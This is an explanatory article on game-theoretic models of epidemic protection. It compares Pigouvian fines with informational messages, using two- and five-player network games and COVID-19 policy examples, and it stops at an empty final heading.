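# Fines and informational messages for raising protective behaviour in epidemics: what game-theoretic models predict

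## Why people protect themselves too little, and two ways to respond

In an epidemic, people can lower their risk of infection by keeping their distance from others, wearing a mask, staying at home or getting vaccinated. These actions burden the person who takes them, who may have to spend money, lose time, see less of other people or put up with a sore arm. They also help others, because someone who never catches the disease cannot pass it on. Since the person taking the action bears all of the burden but gets only part of the benefit, people who consider only their own interests will sometimes skip an action that would have left the group better off overall.

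Two common responses are a fine for people who do not protect themselves and a message explaining how they endanger others. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to predict the effect of each response. *Public Goods Games in Disease Evolution and Spread* (Morison, Fic and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of game theory on epidemics to a vaccination game that Chris Bauch and David Earn described in 2004.

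### Two people and one disease

Suppose Ana and Ben are in regular contact. The disease will reach exactly one of them from outside, with equal chances, and each must decide beforehand, without knowing what the other will do, whether to protect. Staying healthy is worth 100 points and falling ill is worth nothing. Protecting costs 35 points, whatever happens afterwards. If the disease reaches a protected person from outside, that person falls ill with a probability of 50%, where an unprotected person would fall ill for certain. Protection also blocks all transmission between the two of them, in both directions. If neither protects, whoever falls ill infects the other with a probability of 15%; this is the contagion probability, or α. (The rules and numbers come from a game that Gallo, Barak and Langtry (2020) designed for *Social distancing in networks*, an experiment with groups of five.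 Two players are enough to see the problem.)

If neither Ana nor Ben protects, the disease reaches Ana directly half the time and she falls ill. The other half it reaches Ben, who infects her 15% of the time, adding 7.5 percentage points to her risk. Her total risk is 57.5%, so her expected payoff, the average she would get over many repetitions, is 42.5 points. If she protects, she falls ill only when the disease reaches her directly and her protection fails, a risk of 25%. Her expected payoff is then 75 points minus the 35 deducted for protection, or 40. If Ben protects and she does not, he cannot infect her, so her risk is 50% and her expected payoff is 50 points.

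| Expected points (Ana, Ben) | Ben does not protect | Ben protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana does not protect | 42.5, 42.5 | 50, 40 |
| Ana protects | 40, 50 | 40, 40 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. Ana's best response is not to protect, whether or not Ben does. Her expected payoff is then 42.5 instead of 40 if Ben does not protect, and 50 instead of 40 if he does. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so neither protects. This outcome, shown in the top left cell, is an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium), which is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

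Ana and Ben have 85 points in total at this equilibrium. The social optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff, is for exactly one of them to protect, which would give them 90. If Ana did so, she would lose 2.5 points and Ben would gain 7.5. Ben's gain is the external benefit of her protective action, the gain it brings to everyone else. Economists call it under-provision when there is less protective action in equilibrium than at the social optimum, as here, and over-provision when there is more.

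Protection is only partly a public good, which economists define as something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The extra safety Ben gets from Ana's protection fits this definition, but Ana gets most of the benefit herself. Protection cuts her own risk from 57.5% to 25%, which is worth 32.5 points to her, while Ben gains 7.5 points. She declines because she would have to give up 35 points to protect herself, slightly more than she would gain.

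If Ben already protects, her gain is smaller still. Protecting then lowers her risk from 50% to 25%, a gain of 25 percentage points instead of 32.5. Such choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one person does, the less reason the next has to do the same. Vaccination works the same way on a large scale. Once enough people are immune, typically around 90% according to Morison and colleagues, the drawbacks of a vaccine may outweigh the remaining risk of infection, and a person may prefer to free-ride on everyone else's immunity.

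This makes the epidemic game different from the standard public goods game. There, each of N players can put points into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor between 1 and N and shared equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With five players and a factor of 2, a player who puts in 10 points gets 4 of them back and loses 6, whatever the others do, while the group gains 10. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player version. In both games the group does best when everyone contributes, but Ana and Ben do not do best when both protect themselves. The second to do so would spend 35 points on 25 points' worth of health and bring the other no benefit, since the first person's protection already blocks transmission. The pair would have 80 points, fewer than if neither had protected themselves.

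In this example, people protect too little only when α is between 10% and 20%. With one protector, the pair's total is 90 points whatever α is, and with none it is 100 − 100α, so one protector is better for the pair once α exceeds 10%. If Ben is unprotected, Ana gains 25 + 50α points from protecting herself and loses 35, so self-interest alone is enough for her to do it once α exceeds 20%. With a very contagious disease, say α = 65%, one of the two protects without any encouragement and the other sensibly does not.

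### Charging for the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou described the general form of the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He distinguished the private net product of an investment, roughly what it yields to the investor, from its social net product, which also counts its effects on other people. Self-interest produces too much of any activity that does "uncharged disservices" to third parties. Pigou's examples include a landowner's game preserve whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land, factory smoke that dirties a town's washing, and motor cars that wear out the roads. A better contract between buyer and seller will not help, because the people who suffer are not parties to it. The state can remove the divergence between private and social net product "if it so chooses", and Pigou called bounties and taxes the most obvious means. He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and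 to a British petrol duty that paid for roads. One of his cases comes close to epidemics. The National Insurance Act provided for making an employer, a local authority or a water company bear the extra expense when its neglect had caused an exceptionally high sickness rate.

In the more exact modern version, each user of a shared resource should pay the marginal harm, which is the harm that one more user does to everyone (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021, *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*). If l(q) is the harm from a road when a share q of the population drives on it, the charge is the derivative l′(q). People who face this charge drive only if driving is worth more to them than the harm it does, which is also what the social optimum requires.

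In an epidemic, the equivalent of driving is going unprotected, so a Pigouvian fine is charged for not protecting and equals the external benefit forgone at the social optimum. For Ana and Ben it is 7.5 points. If neither protects, each now gets 42.5 − 7.5 = 35, so Ana does better to protect and get 40. Once she does, Ben gets 50 − 7.5 = 42.5 if he stays unprotected and 40 if he protects, so he stays unprotected. The fine therefore produces the social optimum, which is one protector. The roles could equally be reversed, because the game doesn't determine who protects. Somebody else receives the 7.5 points Ben pays, so the total payoff counts the fine as a transfer rather than a loss.

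A larger fine gives a worse result. With a fine of 15 points, Ben would get only 35 by staying unprotected, so he protects himself too, and the pair's total drops to 80. Neither person pays a fine, but together they are worse off than with no policy. The fine has overshot by causing over-provision, meaning more protection than is best for the pair.

Setting the right charge does not entirely remove the danger. Babaioff and colleagues show that a Pigouvian charge guarantees that the social optimum is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. In their model, the social cost of a bad equilibrium can be any multiple of the social cost at the optimum. They can rule this out when each additional user does more harm than the one before. Ana and Ben meet that condition, since the first of them to go unprotected harms nobody and the second harms the other by 7.5 points. But harm can also level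 off as the number of users rises, and then they can no longer rule out such an equilibrium.

### Telling people about the harm

A fine works by changing payoffs. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) also quotes their condition that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Taxes, fines and jail sentences are therefore not nudges, as *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) points out. The word "significantly" makes small charges harder to classify. *Nudging to move*, a review of programmes that promote physical activity, uses a classification by Münscher and colleagues that groups a 5-cent tax on shopping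 bags with defaults, as techniques for designing the options and their consequences. Epidemic fines of hundreds or thousands of dollars are clearly too large to be nudges.

Nudges work in quite different ways. An informational message, such as a video on harm to others or a poster with infection figures, only tells people something. A default determines what happens to people who do nothing. For example, a clinic might book everyone a vaccination appointment and let them cancel. A reminder prompts people who may have forgotten.

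The prediction that a nudge will do nothing applies only to informational messages. Suppose Ana watches a video about how she might infect Ben. She learns about his 7.5 points, but she doesn't count them in her decision, so she still compares 40 with 42.5, or 40 with 50, and still doesn't protect herself. This is why Gallo and colleagues write that a purely informational message has no impact on the standard rational agent, by which they mean a player who cares only about their own payoff and already knows the odds. A booked appointment, however, reduces the effort of getting vaccinated, which Ana does weigh. Reminders act on forgetfulness, and the players in the model never forget anything, so the model yields no useful prediction about reminders. A trial in which text-message reminders raised vaccination would therefore not count against the prediction about informational messages.

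### The choice in 2020

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to choose between fines and informational messages with little evidence on either. Singapore chose heavy penalties from the start. Its safe-distancing rules, announced in the Ministry of Health's *Promulgation of regulations under Infectious Diseases Act* (2020), took effect just before midnight on 26 March and carried a fine of up to S$10,000, up to six months in prison, or both. According to The Jakarta Post's *Too close Singapore's new virus fighting rules could lead to prison* (2020), which put the maximum fine at US$6,990, the rules made it an offence to deliberately sit less than a metre from another person in a public place or to stand that close in a queue.

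The United Kingdom began with advice. On 16 March 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, urged people to avoid unnecessary contact and to stay away from pubs and theatres. INGSA, a network for science advice to governments, classed this step as "Advisory" in *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory, tells Britons to avoid non-essential contact* (2020). Six days later SPI-B, the behavioural science group among the government's scientific advisers, set out further options in *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020*. The group thought that people felt too little responsibility for infecting others, and recommended messages explaining the duty to protect them. It also recommended considering legal compulsion. It rated the messages as highly effective if other measures accompanied them, and compulsion as possibly highly effective if people accepted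 it and the authorities enforced it, though with a risk of unwelcome side effects. The group acknowledged that these ratings were quick expert judgements.

*The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020* came into force on 26 March, four days after that paper and on the same day as Singapore's rules. The Regulations allowed officials to issue fixed penalty notices to adults whom they reasonably believed to have broken the rules. India's home ministry made face covers compulsory in public places on 15 April and told district magistrates to enforce its directives "through fines and penal action", as The Quint reported in *MHA Lays Down Social Distancing Guidelines for Offices, Factories*.

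Gallo and colleagues describe the UK and India as countries that relied on messages at first and introduced fines after violations proved common. The description is fair, but it is weak evidence about how well messages work, because in England the first fixed penalties came ten days after the prime minister's advice, and the messages continued alongside the fines.

Modellers can use a game to assess fines and messages separately. They first specify who meets whom, what people give up to protect themselves and how easily the disease spreads. They then compare the equilibrium with the social optimum. If the two coincide, as they do for Ana and Ben once α exceeds 20%, there is nothing for a fine to correct. If there is a gap, modellers can use the external benefit of protection to set the fine, then solve the game again with the fine included to see whether it leads to too much protection. For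 a message, they check whether it changes anything that a self-interested player takes into account. They can then extend the model to a whole population in which infections unfold over time, and compare its predictions with what people do.

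## Writing down the game and finding the gap

Ana and Ben's game is a small version of the one Gallo and colleagues designed for groups of five. The method is the same with five players, but who meets whom then matters, and a four-cell table can't show every combination of choices.

### The rules and the payoffs

The payoffs and odds are the same as for Ana and Ben. A player gives up c = 35 points to protect and earns b = 100 points for staying healthy, and a protected player reached by the disease from outside falls ill with probability γ = 0.5. The disease still reaches exactly one person from outside, whom Gallo and colleagues call patient zero, but each player now has a one in five chance of being patient zero.

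The disease spreads in steps from an unprotected patient zero. Patient zero meets each unprotected contact once and infects each with probability α. Everyone who has just fallen ill then meets each of their healthy, unprotected contacts once and infects each with the same probability. The process ends when a step produces no new cases. As before, protection blocks all transmission between players.

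Gallo and colleagues used two networks. In the complete network, everyone is in contact with everyone else. In the star network, four outer players are in contact only with a fifth player, the hub, so the disease can pass from one outer player to another only through the hub. They ran each network with α at 15% and at 65%. Barak, Gallo and colleagues (2022) ran the same game in China with α only at 65%, in *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase*.

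A protected player can fall ill only as patient zero, which happens with probability γ/5 = 0.1. An unprotected player's risk, p, depends on the network, on α and on who else protects. If f is the fine for not protecting, the expected payoffs are:

Protecting: (1 − γ/5) × b − c = 0.9 × 100 − 35 = 55 points

Not protecting: (1 − p) × b − f = 100 − 100p − f points

Without a fine, f is zero, and protecting pays at least as well as not protecting when 55 ≥ 100 − 100p, or p ≥ 0.45. So a self-interested player protects when the risk of infection without protection is at least 45%. At exactly 45% the player is indifferent, and the *Supplementary Information to “Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan”* (2022) by Barak and colleagues allows an indifferent player to protect in equilibrium. For Ana and Ben the threshold was 60%, because each had a one in two chance of being patient zero, so protection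 left them with a risk of 25% instead of 10%.

### When everyone meets everyone

In the complete network, an unprotected player's risk depends only on how many others are also unprotected. Take α = 65%.

If Ana is the only unprotected player, she can fall ill only as patient zero, so her risk is 0.20.

If Ben is unprotected too, there is also a 0.20 chance that the disease reaches him first, and he then infects her with probability 0.65. Her total risk is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.33.

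With a third unprotected player, Cleo, the disease has two routes from Ben to Ana. Ben may infect Ana directly, with probability 0.65, or he may fail to infect her but infect Cleo, who then infects Ana, with probability 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.148. The total probability that the disease spreads from Ben to Ana is therefore 0.798. The same holds if the disease starts with Cleo, so Ana's risk is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.798 = 0.52.

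With four unprotected players, the infection has more indirect routes to Ana, and an outbreak that starts with any of the other three reaches her with probability 0.907. Her risk is then 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.907 = 0.74. With all five unprotected, her risk is 0.97.

The next table gives these risks, the same risks at α = 15%, and the group's total payoff. Gallo and colleagues and Barak and colleagues give the number of protectors in each equilibrium and optimum. The infection risks and total payoffs are new calculations from their published parameters.

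| Players protecting | Risk of each unprotected player, α = 15% | Group total, α = 15% | Risk of each unprotected player, α = 65% | Group total, α = 65% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.5% | 312.3 | 97.2% | 14.0 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 328.9 | 74.4% | 157.4 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 329.7 | 51.9% | 254.3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 319.0 | 33.0% | 299.0 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 300.0 | 20.0% | 300.0 |
| 5 | – | 275.0 | – | 275.0 |

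At α = 65%, the game is in equilibrium only when three of the five players protect. The two unprotected players each face a risk of 33%, below the 45% threshold, so they have no reason to start protecting. A protector who stopped would be one of three unprotected players and face a risk of 52%, so the protectors have no reason to stop. With two or fewer protectors, an unprotected player faces a risk above 45% and would rather protect. With four or five, a protector could stop and face a risk of only 33% or 20%, respectively.

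Protection is under-provided, since the social optimum has four protectors and the equilibrium has three, but the group's total differs by only one point (300 against 299). The fourth protector would lose 12 points, going from 67 to 55, and the last unprotected player would gain 13, going from 67 to 80. Players acting only in their own interest already raise the group's total from 14 points to 299.

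The gap is only one point, but the difference in illness is larger. The expected number of infections is 0.96 in equilibrium (three people at 10% risk and two at 33%) and 0.60 at the optimum. The fourth protector prevents more than a third of the expected infections, a benefit of 36 points, but bears a distancing burden of 35 points. The equilibrium therefore looks like a serious failure when only cases are counted, and almost no failure when the burden of distancing is included.

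At α = 15% the position is reversed. Each player's risk is only 37.5% even if nobody protects, so nobody does. The group gets about 312 points, when it could get about 330 with two protectors. The first protector would add 16.6 points to the total and the second only 0.8. The milder disease leaves far more for a policy to correct than the other disease does, because it is dangerous enough for protection to benefit the group but too mild for any one player to choose protection alone.

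Gallo and colleagues also solved the game for every other value of α. As α rises in the complete network, the equilibrium number of protectors increases from zero to one at just under 20%, to two at just under 30% and to three at about 50%. The optimal number reaches each of these levels at a lower α: one at about 10%, two at just under 15% and three at about 24%. It reaches four at about 62%. Between roughly 50% and 62%, both numbers are three, so there is no gap. The complete network therefore has too few protectors at many values of α but not all, and the shortfall does not grow steadily as the disease becomes more contagious.

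All this assumes that the players can agree on who protects. At α = 65%, any three of the five can be the protectors, which makes ten equilibria, and five identical players have no way of choosing among them under the rules. There is also an equilibrium in which each player protects at random with the same probability, about 61%. The average number of protectors is still close to three, but sometimes all five protect and sometimes hardly anyone does. Since each player must be indifferent between protecting and not protecting, each expects 55 points, and the group's total is 275. The group then loses 24 points through poor coordination, far more than it loses through the lack of a fourth protector.

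### When one player meets everyone

In the star network, the hub and the outer players face different risks. If nobody protects, the hub is patient zero with probability 0.20. With probability 0.80, patient zero is an outer player, who then infects the hub with probability α. The hub's total risk of infection is therefore 0.20 + 0.80α.

An outer player can fall ill by being patient zero, by catching the disease from the hub when the hub is patient zero, or by catching it through the hub when one of the other three outer players is patient zero. The last route requires two transmissions, so the outer player's risk is 0.20 + 0.20α + 0.60α².

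At α = 15% these come to 32% for the hub and about 24% for an outer player. Both are under 45%, so nobody protects and the group gets 370.6 points. If the hub protected, the disease could not spread and the group's total would rise to 375, so the hub should protect for the group's benefit. But each outer player would gain 4.35 points while the hub would lose 13, so a self-interested hub does not protect.

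At α = 65%, the hub's risk is 72%, which gives it ample reason to protect itself. Once it does, each outer player's risk falls from 58% to 20%, so none of them has a reason to protect themselves too. Only the hub protects itself, which is also the social optimum.

| Network | α | Equilibrium | Social optimum | Total in equilibrium | Total at optimum | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
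| Complete | 15% | Nobody protects | Two players protect | 312.3 | 329.7 | 17.4 |
| Complete | 65% | Three players protect | Four players protect | 299.0 | 300.0 | 1.0 |
| Star | 15% | Nobody protects | The hub protects | 370.6 | 375.0 | 4.4 |
| Star | 65% | The hub protects | The hub protects | 375.0 | 375.0 | 0 |

At other values of α, the star network can produce the opposite problem. The hub should protect once α passes 13%, and does so in equilibrium once α passes 31%. But Gallo and colleagues found other equilibria in which outer players protect and the hub does not. Two outer players protect in a narrow band around α = 60%, and three do once α exceeds 72%.

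This is easiest to see when α is 80%. Suppose three outer players protect. The hub then has only one dangerous contact and a risk of 36%, so it goes unprotected. Because the hub is unprotected, each of the three would face a 49% risk if they stopped, so they keep protecting. Nobody wants to change, so the players over-provide protection even without a fine. The group gets 293 points instead of 375, and three people bear a cost that one could have borne for all of them.

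### Earlier models of protection on networks

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, showed that every social network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute to a shared good and the rest free-ride. Pathak and Kulkarni (2022), in *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks*, describe this model and adapt it to epidemics. Each person chooses how much effort to make, and their payoff is b(own effort + contacts' effort) − c × own effort, where the benefit b rises more slowly as total effort grows and c is the cost of each unit of effort. At a total effort of e\*, one more unit would bring as much benefit as it costs. Each person's best response is to make up any shortfall between their contacts' effort and e\*, and to do nothing if there is none.

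In the equilibria where each person contributes either fully or not at all, no two contributors are in contact, and everyone else is in contact with at least one contributor. On a star network, either the hub alone contributes or all the outer players do. On a complete network, only one person contributes.

Players still free-ride in the five-player epidemic game, but that pattern does not hold, since three players who are all in contact with one another protect in the complete network at α = 65%. One reason is that a contact's effort fully replaces one's own in Bramoullé and Kranton's model, whereas Ana's mask does not reduce the chance that Ben is patient zero. The other is that effort in their model benefits only direct contacts, while a disease can arrive from a contact's contact.

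Gallo and colleagues place their game closer to two models of contagion that grew partly out of computer security. In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) objected to the usual presumption that people must protect themselves too little because protection also helps others. Protective actions are also strategic substitutes, so if one person does too little, others may respond by doing too much.

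Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a star network with a hub and four outer members, each of whom buys a probability of being immune. In one equilibrium, the hub buys only 20% and the outer members buy 100%. At the social optimum, the hub buys 100% and the outer members buy 20%. The equilibrium has fewer expected infections, 0.16 against 0.64, but four people buy full immunity where one would have been enough. The paper could rule out such cases only under extra conditions, such as costs that rise steeply enough combined with a network that has no loops. It also showed that if everyone has the same position in the network and behaves the same way, there is always too little protection.

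*Contagion Risk and Network Design* (Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, 2015) adds a designer who chooses the network before its members decide whether to protect. If an intelligent attacker, such as a hacker, picks the target, protecting can push the attack onto somebody else, so members may protect too much. If the target is random, as in an epidemic, the paper finds under-protection but no over-protection. This seems to conflict with the star examples, probably because the designer can avoid troublesome networks and the paper's solution for random attacks picks the best equilibrium on whatever network the designer chooses. Ana and Ben's health ministry can't choose the network or count on the best equilibrium.

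Cerdeiro and colleagues also noticed that people facing a random threat protect themselves only if they are sufficiently exposed, so a designer may want a dense network to make them do so. The same effect appears in the five-player game, where three players protect themselves in the complete network at α = 65% and one does in the star. But the group scores lower in the complete network, with 299 points against 375 in the star, because the game doesn't reward players for having contacts. In Cerdeiro and colleagues' model, members benefit from being connected to others who survive.

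None of the four gaps in the table exceeds 6% of the optimal total, but gaps may be larger in larger groups. In *Prophylaxis of Epidemic Spreading with Transient Dynamics*, Bouveret and Mandel (2020) studied people who invest in making their own contacts less contagious while they wait for a treatment. They proved that in the worst cases, the inefficiency of self-interested choices can grow in proportion to the number of people.

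### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Only some of the game's simplifications affect these results much. Changing one assumption at a time and solving the game again with the same costs and benefits shows which ones do.

The players are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average points and not how much the points vary. Gallo and colleagues argue that risk-averse players would protect at least as much, however one models their aversion, because protection makes payoffs less variable. This holds for moderate aversion. A standard formula values x points at −e^(−ax), where a larger a means stronger risk aversion. Setting a to 0.02 lowers the 45% threshold to 36%. One player would then protect in the complete network at α = 15%, where nobody did before. The star at α = 65% would gain a second equilibrium, in which three outer players protect instead of the hub.

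But the argument fails for players who are extremely averse to risk. The worst result in the game is to spend points on protection and fall ill anyway, which leaves a player with −35 points, so someone who dreads that result above all will avoid protecting. When a = 0.05, the threshold rises to 61%, and in the complete network at α = 65% only two players protect instead of three.

The assumption that the disease reaches exactly one player matters more. Cerdeiro and colleagues also make it, and note that it differs in substance from letting the disease hit each member of the network independently. Suppose instead that each player in the five-player game has an independent one in five chance of catching the disease from outside. The average number of outside exposures is still one, and protection is still worth 55 points, but there may now be no exposures or several.

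In the complete network at α = 65%, when three players are unprotected, each one's risk falls from 52% to 43%, just under the threshold. The equilibrium drops from three protectors to two, and the optimum from four to three. The equilibrium total is about 280 points and the optimal total about 304, so the gap between them grows from 1 point to 24. At α = 15%, the gap shrinks from 17 points to 2.5. The finding that self-interest is nearly enough against the more contagious disease therefore depends on a detail of the rules that few people would question.

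Another assumption is that protection halves the risk of infection from outside the group but blocks all spread between players, so even a protected patient zero infects nobody. When the other four players protect, the fifth therefore faces a 20% risk of infection at any value of α. Protecting would take 35 points from that player and reduce the expected loss from illness by only 10. It would also help no one else, so the optimum never has all five protecting.

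Real masks and vaccines protect imperfectly. If protected players could still infect each other, the fifth player to adopt protection would bring some benefit to the others, which would weaken the case for leaving somebody unprotected. Protection would also be less valuable to the person using it, so self-interested players would adopt it only at a higher risk. Whether the gap widens or narrows overall depends on how imperfect the protection is.

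Finally, everyone knows the network and their own position in it. This hardly matters in the complete network, where all positions are alike, but it matters a lot in the star. Suppose the players at α = 65% know that one of them is the hub but must decide before learning which. An unprotected player's risk is then an average over all possible positions. It is 46% with four unprotected players, barely enough to make one of them protect, and 34% with three. Two players protect in equilibrium, and most of the time neither is the hub. The expected total is about 309 points, compared with 375 when the hub knows its position.

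## Choosing the size of the fine

With a fine of f points for going unprotected, protecting pays at least as well as not protecting when 55 ≥ 100 − 100p − f, which rearranges to:

p ≥ 0.45 − f/100

Each point of the fine lowers the threshold, the risk at which a player chooses protection, by one percentage point. Gallo and colleagues and Barak and colleagues both used a 15-point fine, which lowers the threshold from 45% to 30%. This assumes that the authorities catch everyone who goes unprotected and collect every fine.

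In the complete network, a fine can't reduce the number of protectors. An unprotected player's risk there rises with the number of others who are unprotected, so in equilibrium as many players go unprotected as the threshold allows. A lower threshold allows the same number or fewer. (The star network is less simple, because there it also matters who protects.)

### The fines that reach the optimum

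At α = 65%, the optimum has four protectors, and any fine from 12 to just under 25 points keeps the group there. A protector who stopped would be one of two unprotected players and face a risk of 33%, so the threshold must be no higher than 33%, which requires a fine of at least 12 points. The one unprotected player faces a risk of 20% and should stay unprotected, so the threshold must remain above 20%, which requires a fine of less than 25 points.

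At α = 15%, the optimum has two protectors. If one of them stopped, four players would be unprotected, each with a risk of 31.5%, so the fine must be at least 45 − 31.5 = 13.5 points to keep both protecting. The three unprotected players each face a risk of 26.8%, so the fine must stay below 45 − 26.8 = 18.2 points to avoid pushing them to protect as well.

The table shows the smallest fine at which at least a given number of players protect themselves. It also shows the harm that each unprotected player does to the rest of the group.

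| Players protecting | Smallest fine, α = 15% | Harm per unprotected player, α = 15% | Smallest fine, α = 65% | Harm per unprotected player, α = 65% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 0 | 91.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 14.3 | 0 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25.0 | – | 25.0 | – |

The experiments used a fine of 15 points, which is within both correct ranges. Barak and colleagues, who used only the higher α, write that they calibrated the fine to correct the complete network.

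A fine below the range does the group little harm. At α = 15%, a fine of 10 points produces only one protector, but the group still gains 16.6 of the 17.4 points available. At α = 65%, the group misses out on only one point if the fine is too small.

### Charging for the harm

The Pigouvian fine equals the benefit to the other players when the last player needed to reach the optimum takes protection. At α = 65%, the optimum has four protected players, and the fourth player's protection is worth 13 points to the one left unprotected. At α = 15%, the optimum has two protected players. The second player's protection lowers the risk for each of the three unprotected players from 31.5% to 26.8%, which is worth about 14.3 points to them in total. Both fines fall within the ranges that produce the optimum.

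The right size for a fine depends on when the harm is measured. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) describes a factory that does 50 cents' worth of smoke damage with each extra unit of output, but would do only 20 cents' worth once it had made the best adjustments. The right tax is 20 cents, because a tax of 50 cents would cut the smoke by more than is worthwhile.

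The same mistake is easy to make in the five-player game. With α at 15% and nobody protecting, each unprotected player does 24.1 points of harm to the others. If the health ministry set the fine at that amount, four players would protect where two are enough, and the group's total would be 300 points, compared with 312 if the ministry had done nothing. If the ministry then measured the harm again, it would find that the one remaining unprotected player harms nobody, and it would cut the fine to zero. Everyone would then stop protecting, and the measured harm would return to 24.1 points. This cycle could repeat forever. Baumol and Oates considered this kind of repeated adjustment and warned that it need not settle at the right tax.

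The Pigouvian fine can also be the wrong size when the ministry measures the harm at the optimum. At α = 55%, three players protect without any fine, which is also the best number. The third protector's external benefit is about 33 points, but a fine of that size would make all five players protect and lower the total from 303 points to 275. A fine equal to the external benefit of the last protector needed is never too small, because the optimum includes that player only if the benefit covers what they lose by protecting. But it can be too large, because the same fine also applies to the next player, whose protection may help others much less.

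A charge that varies with the harm avoids this. Suppose each unprotected player pays the figure in the harm column for the number of players who protect. At α = 15%, the three unprotected players pay 7.5 points each and prefer that to protecting. A protector who stopped would pay 14.3 and end up with 54.2 points instead of 55. At α = 65%, the one unprotected player pays nothing, while anyone else who stopped protecting would pay 13. At α = 55%, the two unprotected players would pay 11 points each, and three players would protect, as they should.

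This works because the charge makes each player's own gain from switching equal to the whole group's gain. Babaioff and colleagues analyse a tax of the same form, which depends on how many people are using the resource. In the complete network, at both values of α in the experiments, each additional unprotected player does more harm than the one before, so the bad equilibria they warn about don't arise. The drawback is that players must predict what others will do to know how much they will be charged, whereas an ordinary fine is a fixed sum.

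### Why there is a range and not a single value

Economics textbooks usually give one correct tax. Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *Pigouvian Taxation with Administrative Costs*, derive it for firms that choose how much of a harmful activity to do. A firm expands until one more unit is worth exactly the tax, t. The best level for society is where one more unit is worth exactly the harm it does, e. The two levels match only if t = e, because even a small change in the tax changes every firm's level.

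Ana either protects or doesn't, so changing the fine has no effect on her until the threshold passes the risk she faces. In the complete network at α = 65%, an unprotected player's risk jumps from 20% to 33% when a second player goes unprotected, and the correct range is as wide as that jump, 13 points. At α = 15%, the corresponding jump is from 26.8% to 31.5%, so the range is less than 5 points wide.

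Yes-or-no choices alone don't guarantee a range of fines that are exactly right. Polinsky and Shavell also consider firms that either take part at a fixed level or stay out, and they assume that the benefit of taking part varies smoothly from firm to firm. Some firm is then on the verge of dropping out at any tax, so again only one tax is exactly right. The five-player game has a wide range because it has few players and they all give up the same 35 points. In a city of a million people who give up different amounts, the range would shrink almost to a single value, though a fine close to that value would lose very little.

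Conversely, continuous choices can leave a range of penalties that work equally well when the best choice is at an extreme. In *A Microscopic Epidemic Model and Pandemic Prediction Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2020), people choose any level of activity from 0 to 1. One of four people is infected. Infected people have nothing more to lose, so this person chooses full activity and the three healthy people stay at home. Liu then adds a penalty for infected people that rises with their activity. The infected person now stays at home, and the other three go out as usual. If an infection counts as 1 and a day at home as 0.37, the total loss falls from 2.10 to 1.37. Doubling the penalty would change nothing, because the infected person already stays at home and incurs no penalty. A penalty only for infected people requires a regulator who knows who is infected. The ministry in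 the five-player game doesn't know this when players decide.

### Whether the correction is worth its cost

Before setting a fine, the ministry should check that people would otherwise protect themselves less than is socially optimal. Chen and Toxvaerd (2014), in *The Economics of Vaccination*, find that private decisions generally produce too little vaccination, but produce the right amount under some conditions. They list features that can make private decisions differ from the social optimum, including recovery from infection, imperfect vaccines and differences between people. In the model in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026), infected people never recover, and mass vaccination or some other measure ends the epidemic after a fixed period. Self-interested people in this model start distancing at the socially optimal time, so a fine could not improve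 the outcome and might worsen it.

In the complete network at α = 65%, almost any administrative cost outweighs the one-point gap. At α = 15%, the gap is 17.4 points and three players are still fined under a correct fine, so the fine is worthwhile if administering it costs less than 5.8 points per fined player.

*Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* reports a similar pattern in a model of vaccine markets. The subsidy needed to reach the best coverage is highest for moderately infectious diseases, where free-riding is most common. When a disease is extremely infectious, more people get vaccinated on their own. In the five-player game, once α is above about 62%, the smallest correct fine is 25 − 20α points, which falls from 12 points at α = 65% to 5 at α = 100%.

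According to *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity* (2022), earlier epidemic research on using taxes and subsidies to align self-interested behaviour with the optimum covered only schemes with no administrative costs for the planner.

Polinsky and Shavell show how such costs should change the charge. If the government spends a fixed amount on every firm it taxes, and firms choose only whether to take part, the tax should equal the harm plus that amount, because society bears both when a firm takes part. With a cost of 2 points per fined player, the fine at α = 15% would be 14.3 + 2 = 16.3 points, still within the range. But if the taxpayer bears the fixed cost, for example by filling in the forms, the tax should equal the harm alone, because the paperwork already discourages the activity by the right amount.

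The rule gives the best size for a fine but doesn't determine whether to impose one. At α = 65%, the same 2-point cost gives a fine of 15 points, which meets every test above but leaves the group a point worse off than no policy. Some costs are also hard to express in points. Gallo and colleagues mention, for example, that people may object on principle to the intrusion into their lives.

### Fine, subsidy or mandate

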